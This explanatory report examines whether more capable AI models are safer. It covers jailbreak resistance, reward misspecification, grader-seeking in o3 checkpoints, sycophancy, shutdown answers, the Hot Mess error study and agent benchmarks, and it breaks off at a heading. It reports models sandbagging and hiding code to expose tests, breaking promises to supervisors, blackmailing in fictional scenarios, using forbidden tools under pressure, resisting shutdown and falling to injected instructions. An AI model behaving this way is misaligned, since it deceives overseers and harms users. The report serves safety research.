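AI makes both sides ten times as fast at finding the flaw, and defenders still find it first. But it only halves the time defenders need to repair it, from 60 days to 30, so the flaw is exposed for longer than before. Giving defenders a 30-day head start removes the exposure without changing either side's skill.

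Repairing flaws seems to be slower than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found with its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of repairs for 629, about one in eight. Maintainers had had little time to deal with the latest reports, and may have fixed some flaws without telling the company. Still, Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) also describes the search for flaws as now easy to scale up, while checking, ranking and repairing them lag behind. Bengio and colleagues point to a further delay in critical sectors, where defenders need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it.

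Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a new model, or by making its safeguards hard to defeat. The UK institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but one system took an expert 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work developers put into their defences. The head start is also limited, because in late 2025 models that anyone could download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users can cheaply strip the refusals from such models.

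Defenders can sometimes avoid a race with attackers to find a certain kind of flaw by proving that a program has none. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem.

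The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude instead wrote proofs that the program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs.

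The proofs apply to a simplified model of a computer that runs one thread with a fixed amount of memory. They rule out crashes and memory errors when software calls a library through the tested entry points, but the library could have other bugs. For example, a program that never crashes might still show one customer's records to another. Claude also had to repair some of the code before proving anything about it, and those repairs protect only people who install them.

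## Experiments that vary the size or training of one model family

Tests of dangerous skills often compare models from different years and companies, which differ in much more than skill. Comparisons within a model family reduce these other differences. A family is a set of models that one developer builds to a similar design and trains in a similar way, but at several sizes. If a large Qwen model behaves differently from a small one, a difference in how much companies care about safety is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of a single model from different stages of its training, and so are all the same size.

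Comparisons within one family still have confounds. Size is only a rough measure of capability, and larger models usually gain breadth too. Developers may also train the sizes differently, for instance by having small models imitate large ones. Later checkpoints of a model are more skilled, but they have also had more practice at whatever the training rewards. Most families have only a handful of sizes, so a trend in one family may not appear in another.

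### Larger models with and without safeguards

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied misuse in two model families that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Their danger score multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. A model that refuses every harmful request therefore scores zero however much it knows, while a model that answers them all but knows none of the science would score about 0.25 by guessing.

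Each model was tested as released and again without its safeguards. The table gives the biology results, with scores calculated from the reported figures. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Knowledge | Requests answered, with safeguards | Requests answered, without | Danger score, with | Danger score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
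| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Without safeguards, the score rises with size in both families, though it levels off among the largest Qwen models. With safeguards, most Llama models stay close to zero and the larger Qwen models score well below the smaller ones. Testing only the released Qwen models would therefore suggest that danger falls with size, the opposite of the result without safeguards. The gap between the versions with and without safeguards mostly widens with size, as Dombrowski and colleagues report, but it is slightly narrower for the 70B Llama model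 than for the 8B one, because the 70B model answered more harmful requests with its safeguards in place.

That exception may have little to do with size, because the Llama models come from three different releases, numbered 3.1 to 3.3. The 70B model in the table, from release 3.3, answered 18% of the harmful requests, while the 3.1 model of the same size answered 39%.

Knowledge explains only part of the rise. The unprotected 405B Llama model scores about twice as high as the 1B one because it knows about 1.5 times as much and answers about 1.4 times as many requests. The score may understate the difference, however, because removing safeguards made the models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, and the quality rating fell by 22 points for the smallest Llama model but only 5 for the largest.

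For a model that anyone can download, the score without safeguards is the better guide to what a determined person could get from it. But it does not closely measure that person's chance of success. The trial of laboratory novices showed that a model that does well on tests may be of little help to someone who cannot use its answers.

### When a better agent does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the effects of capability when nobody has bad intent. They trained agents in four simulations (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game) on nine flawed rewards, each a plausible substitute for what a designer would really want. They increased the agents' number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

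In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars into the traffic, slowing it slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road so that the cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered them, never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never completed their commutes.

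As the agents grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly when the agent switched to a different strategy. A developer who extrapolated from smaller agents would have had little warning. The kind of flaw in the reward seems to have mattered. Larger agents did worse in one of the four cases where the reward measured the right things but weighted them badly, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or only part of the road network.

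In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, so greater skill helped even with a flawed reward. A lower true reward did not always mean obvious harm. In the pandemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward was lower because that reward also counted the political damage from acting before people could see the danger.

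These agents were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers chose the flaws. Language models have since exploited scoring flaws that nobody planted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues, cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face.

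### Later training and the grader

Such cases show that capable models sometimes pursue a high score instead of doing the task, but they don't show whether training makes this more common. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for helping its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model "believes" about its grader.

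The researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other, the researchers swapped the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users. They chose trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better.

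They applied this to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The checkpoints differed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the later ones were just better at absorbing whatever they read. On two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

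Højmark and colleagues then ran a more serious test than the one with quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
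|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint gave both the least honest and the most honest results of the four combinations. Later training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader wanted, rather than simply making the model worse. That may look like progress in any test where the model expects to be graded on honesty, but it gives little assurance that the model will be honest in work that nobody grades. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report to regulators, also showed a much larger gap for the late checkpoint. Documents that discussed honesty at length seem to have made the models somewhat more honest overall, so the percentages don't show how honest the models would normally be.

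Reading the models' written reasoning would probably not have revealed the shift, because in tests aimed at this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about graders in between 30% and 32% of cases.

More reinforcement learning gives a model both more skill and more practice at satisfying graders, so the o3 result does not show that skill was responsible. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests provide some evidence that practice matters. Redwood Research's training had led a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to tamper with the tests. On short programming tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choice of style by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift grew from 2 points to 15, and neither model had become larger.

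The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programs, and vigji did not find the same effect in the open model Olmo. The o3 evidence is best read as showing that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency, which fits the theory that varied training favours reward-seeking. Nobody has shown how often that happens, or how much of the tendency remains after the safety training that released models receive.

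### Flattery and talk of shutdown

Researchers have also tracked sycophancy across model sizes and training stages. A sycophantic model abandons a correct answer or a sound position because the user disagrees. Larger models often resist this better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested how long models held their position while a user kept pushing them to change it. Larger models held out longer, as did models trained to reason before answering. In debates, OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 turns out of 5.

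Training to follow instructions could have the opposite effect. When users pressed an unethical view, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model resisted for 1.77 turns before that training and 1.32 after it. Most other families in the comparison showed the same pattern, but Google's Gemma was the exception.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from by distinguishing two behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every model already deferred to claims in its prompt before any training as an assistant. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before that training but appeared in every model afterwards. Developers therefore seem to create part of the problem while making models more useful, and greater size may then reduce it. Neither result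 fits a simple rule that harmful tendencies grow with capability.

Models' statements about shutdown are harder to interpret. Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote a widely used set of questions that ask models, for example, whether they would object to being switched off or to having their goals changed. The answers are statements rather than actions, and they may not be stable. When other researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 one question about disconnection, it switched between the two options almost every time. They picked that example because its answers varied unusually widely, but anyone who had asked only once could have reported either that the model wished to survive or that it had no such wish.

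*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reviews experiments in which leading models tended to avoid shutdown. It reports that instrumental convergence could explain this without any fear of death. In Bostrom's example, a system built to calculate pi would avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop the calculation. If this explanation is right, training models to finish tasks better could strengthen the tendency unless developers also train them to accept interruption.

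### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The experiment with Sonnet 4 comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of how failures change with model size. It examines whether more capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", meaning that their actions serve no consistent goal. The work came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

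Their method divides error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Suppose a person weighs 70 kilograms. A scale that always reads 72 has only bias. A scale that reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half is right on average, so it has only variance. The average squared error is 4 in both cases. A scale that reads 71 half the time and 75 the other half has both bias and variance. Its average reading is 3 too high, so its squared bias is 9, and each reading is 2 away from that average, so its variance is 4. Its average squared error is the sum of the two, 13.

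error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is inconsistent. It is 0 for the scale that always reads 72, 1 for the scale that is right on average, and 4 ÷ 13, or about 0.31, for the last scale.

Hägele and colleagues ran at least 30 attempts at each question or task. They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about graduate-level science and general knowledge. The three closed models also repaired real software and answered questions from Perez and colleagues' set. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and alternative versions gave similar results.

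The clearest result is that, in every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. Telling models to think for longer had a different and weaker effect. It improved accuracy and made most models' errors slightly more consistent.

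The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how difficult the questions were. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Results were similar for science questions and for Gemma 3, but Llama 3 did not show the trend toward less consistent errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted inconsistency better than model size did.

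These trends need not involve goals. With pass-or-fail scoring, the inconsistent share of error on a single test equals the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A small model that always fails a hard test is therefore consistent, and a larger one that sometimes passes is less so. On easy tests, the larger model can be the more consistent one. If a small model passes nine tests 80% of the time and always fails a tenth, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, about half of its total error is inconsistent. If a larger model passes the nine tests 99% of the time and still always fails the tenth, the inconsistent share drops to 8%, because nearly all the remaining error comes from one test. Ordinary improvement could therefore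 produce both of the Qwen3 trends. It would not as easily explain the result about reasoning length, because models generally did worse on the longer questions.

Two further pieces of evidence suggest that more capable systems are less consistent, but both are weak. In one, the researchers trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their systematic errors shrank faster than their inconsistent ones. The other is a survey of 15 people. Some ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second.

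### Would future failures look like accidents?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, by the pseudonymous writer RobertM, soon criticized this inference. It objects that the paper's abstract stressed the cases where larger models were less consistent, although consistency stayed level or improved in most of the size experiments. It also argues that a small model's bias comes from lack of ability. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong is not pursuing a wrong goal, so a fall in that kind of bias is little evidence of whether stronger models will have wrong goals.

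In replies to the essay, the research team agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and inconsistent errors as inconsistent. They defended the rest of their work, saying that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. They also argued that a scheming system would show up in their framework as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

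That defence works only if the system schemes during the test, and does so every time. A careful schemer would answer science questions correctly, leaving no errors to analyse. If a system deliberately sabotaged one run in 20 and did the rest perfectly, it would have a pass rate of 95%, so the method would classify 95% of its error as inconsistent. A reader of RobertM's essay made a related point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is often to vary one's play at random.

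The tasks also left little room for the failures that Pan and colleagues studied. Hägele and colleagues needed questions with a known right answer, and they believe none of their tasks had a meaningfully flawed objective. They acknowledge that bias from a flawed objective could come to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. The o3 experiment suggests the concern is realistic. A model that reliably does whatever its grader rewards would be very consistent, and it would be dangerous wherever the grader is wrong.

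Even the result about reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do this for almost any answer. Any model's answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions themselves. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

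The study is weak evidence against a scenario in which a model's skills become reliable well before its goals become right. Models in that scenario would fail in the same way each time, and the models in these experiments mostly did not. But these were 2025 models doing tasks with answer keys, and the failures that worry Greenblatt would occur in stronger systems with reasons to hide them. The experiments provide almost no evidence about those failures.

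### Why the share of error is not an amount of harm

Even if larger models' errors do become less consistent, that would not show whether the models are more or less dangerous. In the invented figures below, each error is either consistent or inconsistent.

| Errors | Small model, 1,000 tasks | Large model, 1,000 tasks | Large model, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 150 | 10 | 100 |
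| Inconsistent | 50 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 400 |
| Inconsistent share | 25% | 75% | 75% |

For the same amount of work, the large model makes fewer errors of both kinds, although the share of errors that are inconsistent is three times as high. If people then give it ten times as much work, it makes twice as many errors as the small model did, and that share stays the same. Neither comparison accounts for severity, since a wrong answer in a quiz and a wrong command to a power plant each count as one error.

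The type of error affects which safeguards work. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. A company could reduce scattered errors by asking the model several times and combining the answers. This would not fix an error that every copy of the model makes, and it is often impractical for actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database. But consistent errors are easier to catch in advance, because a failure that happens every time will appear in the first test that covers it.

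An inconsistent system can still be powerful. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, had earlier suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that high intelligence might then make up for low coherence. For example, on an invented scale, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30, while one with a capability of 20 that applies 90% coherently has 18.

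## Comparisons across models from different developers

Comparisons within one family can isolate the effect of size or training, but people choose among models from many companies. Researchers therefore give models from several developers the same capability and safety tests to find out whether the more capable ones are also safer.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 chat models by their combined results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the rank correlation between that ranking and the models' results on common safety benchmarks. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

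| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer popular misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Replies closer to what people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences in how the model treats groups of people | +0.33 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | More attacks on the model's refusals fail | −0.28 to −0.43 |
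| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Less knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

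Many of the benchmarks that rose with capability test what a model knows. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize that an act is wrong, while the sycophancy test measures what the model does. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between moral knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it for a new benchmark without measuring that benchmark's correlation with capability. The WMDP result is almost guaranteed, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe whether or not a model would share it. The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker than its rank correlation suggests, because scores differed little between models and a rank correlation uses only their order.

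A score can depend as much on its formula as on the behaviour it describes. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, a common measure of how well stated confidence matches accuracy, but only 0.20 with calibration error, which measures that match alone. The Brier score adds a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model always says it is 85% sure and is right 95% of the time, while another always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Only the second is perfectly calibrated, but the first gets the better Brier score (0.06 against 0.24, where lower is better).

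### Capability against three outcomes

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and mostly answered questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave as agents, starting with 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging each model's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

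The researchers compared capability with three outcomes. The first was success at 40 retail tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated customer. The second was restraint, measured as the share of 100 decisions in which a model neither blackmailed someone nor leaked information when a fictional scenario gave it the chance. The third was resistance to harmful requests, which they tested by putting 50 forbidden requests into each of three published jailbreaks. They had first tried a single jailbreak, but half the models refused every request, so those models could not be compared with one another.

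They later repeated the two safety measures on a larger panel that included newer models and 12 developers.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first panel | Correlation, larger panel | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| Resisting harmful requests | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to +0.69 |

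The correlation in the first panel was −0.44, which suggested that more capable models are more willing to blackmail, but its interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09. Among the 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07. The interval for the change also includes zero, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the relationship has faded with newer models.

The evidence for a difference between the two outcomes is stronger than the evidence for any single safety correlation. Across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 1.00 lower than its correlation with success on the retail tasks (interval 0.49 to 1.48 lower). More capable models did better at serving customers without a similar improvement in avoiding blackmail and leaks. The researchers did not repeat the retail tasks on newer models, so nobody knows whether the difference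 holds among them.

These results give little support to the claim that more capable models have a stronger tendency to cause harm. However, they could understate that tendency in the stronger models if those models more often recognize a fictional scenario as a test.

### What a few dozen models can show

Wang and colleagues found that results from a small panel of models can be misleading. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, and the ability to recognize harmless behaviour in R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of what agents did. This suggested that models that resisted harmful tasks were also more likely to misjudge harmless behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5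 in either direction.

Larger panels of models are better, but still too small to detect modest correlations. A study would need roughly 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level, and nearly 200 for a correlation of 0.2. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 40 models from 12 developers provide less evidence than 40 unrelated ones would.

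A panel of 40 can still rule out strong relationships. The interval for avoiding blackmail and leaks in the larger panel runs from −0.54 to +0.22, which is hard to reconcile with either capability reliably bringing restraint or misconduct rising steeply across the whole range of models. A moderate relationship in the harmful direction remains possible.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion from a smaller panel, describing capability as "largely decoupled" from safety. It compared 12 models' safety with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.6, so the study could easily have missed a substantial relationship in either direction.

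The results of a comparison depend on the range of models tested as well as their number. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models' advice to people whose choices are restricted by circumstances such as statelessness or debt bondage. They conclude that stronger models do not give consistently safer advice. Yet the rank correlation between the overall quality of the advice and its safety, calculated from their published scores, is about +0.87 across all 15 models and only about +0.14 among the eight with the best overall scores. Much of the difference comes from the four weakest models, whose advice was both poor and unsafe. Overall scores are therefore much more useful for judging safety when comparing a leading model with a very weak one than when choosing among leading models.

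### Differences between developers

Models with similar capability can behave very differently. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, three models had similar capability scores, but OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The researchers adjusted for capability and compared the seven developers with at least three models each. Differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and about 57% of the variation in resisting harmful requests.

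A correlation across developers can reflect which companies are in the panel. Suppose a careful company's models are all highly capable and resist 95% of harmful requests, while a careless company's models are all weaker and resist 50%. Capability and safety would be strongly correlated across the two companies, even if making a model more capable had no effect on its safety at either one. But the mix of companies does not seem to be the main reason that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened in the larger panel. When the researchers drew groups from that panel with the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was still only −0.17.

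Looking within each developer avoids this problem, but it leaves very few models to compare.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

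Mistral's perfect negative correlation is based on only four models and could be due to chance. Four models in random order would produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, about one time in twelve. The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and +0.26. Safety training may explain the positive figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Wang and colleagues did not test what caused the differences. Their exam-based measure also leaves out skills such as planning and using tools, so two models with the same score may differ in capability.

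*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between developers when it scored 19 reasoning models on how they handled harmful requests, including what they wrote while reasoning. Safety scores in the DeepSeek-R1 series rose from 34 out of 100 for the smallest model to 51 for the largest, at 671 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with only 8 billion parameters scored 67. The Qwen3 series peaked at 76 with a 30-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 at 235 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute such declines to a tendency to help with everything, which can lead a model to comply even after it has detected a risk.

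### Whether a failed attempt counts as safe

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they count as unsafe. The invented figures below describe two models given the same harmful tasks.

| Invented figures | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | 60% | 30% |
| Succeeds when it attempts | 30% | 90% |
| Completes the harmful task | 18% | 27% |

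The stronger model is twice as safe if we count attempts, but the weaker one is safer if we count completed harm. Completed harm is the better guide to what each model would do with those tasks today. The attempt rate is the better warning of what could happen if the weaker model became more skilled without changing its behaviour, because it would then complete 54% of the tasks.

PropensityBench measures how often AI agents try to use a forbidden tool, which takes almost no skill. Each agent also has a safe tool and is explicitly warned about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure to finish, for example because a deadline is close or money is running out. Using the forbidden tool once counts as a failure, and the tool requires no input, so a small model can fail as easily as a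 large one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed in 67% of scenarios and Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, while OpenAI's o3 failed in 11%.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these failures. The 2024 correlations showed the same gap between moral knowledge and conduct. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 16% to 59% and GPT-4o's rose from 46% to 61%. The difference between the two models shrank from 30 points to 2.

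BAD-ACTS, by contrast, tests whether an agent carries out a harmful action. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five teams of AI agents for jobs such as planning travel and writing code. One agent in each team secretly tried to manipulate the others into a specific harmful action, such as sending a message that asks for payment details. An attack counted as successful only if the records of tool use showed the action. Attacks succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to behave harmfully.

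That result may partly reflect competence. Some of the actions take several steps, such as generating a misleading image and then putting it into an article, and a weaker agent may agree to help but make a mistake along the way. Stronger agents may also be better at following a colleague's instructions, which is useful unless the colleague is hostile. The finding matters to a company that uses such teams whether skill or willingness causes the harm, but it is weaker evidence that capable models are more inclined to do harm.

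*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models in seven areas of risk. Newer models' safety scores gradually declined in three of them: hacking, persuasion, and collusion between agents to commit fraud. The hacking tests measure whether a model can break into a system, and the persuasion tests measure whether it can change opinions, so a model that becomes more skilled at either will score as less safe even if its inclinations stay the same. A newer model is also not necessarily more capable. None of the models crossed the lab's "red lines", its thresholds for intolerable risk, and in hacking none reached even the lower early-warning threshold.

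AgentHarm scores the share of a harmful task that an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, but it had the second-lowest GPQA score and was the worst at recognizing harmless behaviour in R-Judge. Failed attempts probably don't fully explain the AgentHarm scores, because the scores had a correlation of 0.69 with how often models refused.

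A weak model can also fail to give an answer that testers can score. InjecAgent, another of the benchmarks, hides an attacker's instructions in the information an agent reads. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 items, and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score rises to 74% if invalid responses count as safe, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71%, but falls to 12% if they count as successful attacks, while Gemini's score barely changes. More capable models tended to give valid responses more often, so a study that counts unusable output as safe will tend to overstate the safety of weaker models.

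Some scores reward a model that does not distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. R-Judge's headline score combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

### Capability as a magnifier

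An agent may look safer on harder tasks because it fails at them. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful tasks that varied in length and in how well they concealed the user's intent. For example, a request to find sellers of bomb-making materials might appear as one step in an agricultural research project. Models generally refused less often when the intent was better hidden. But some refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. The researchers think these models could not plan the longer tasks, and that their failures looked like refusals.

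Having to plan also seems to have made the models refuse less often. When the researchers told the models which tool to use at each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 39% to 78%. A developer who tested a model only with preselected tools would overestimate how often it refuses when it has to choose the tools itself.

Ma and colleagues found no simple relationship between capability and safety. They argue that capability magnifies whatever safety profile a model already has. Their main evidence is a pair of Alibaba models, the two most capable in the study. The standard version of Qwen3-235B refused 74% of the harmful tasks, while the version trained to reason at length refused 27%. The researchers consider a model like the reasoning version the most dangerous kind, because it can reliably carry out the harmful tasks it does not refuse.

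The idea fits the expected-harm product, but the experiment gives it little direct support. The reasoning version carried out 69% of the harmful steps across all tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B carried out 79%. If refused tasks contributed almost nothing to those figures, both models completed about 95% of the harmful steps in the tasks they accepted, so the larger model's extra capability did not increase the harm per accepted task. The researchers simulated the tools and prepared their outputs in advance, which may have made the tasks easier than in real use.

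The timing of a model's refusals can matter as much as their frequency. GPT-5 and the standard Qwen3-235B refused at similar rates, but GPT-5 carried out 14% of the harmful steps overall, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started the task. Most of the other models assessed the request at the start and rarely reconsidered, so they were unlikely to stop a disguised task that got past that check.

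### One model, different faults

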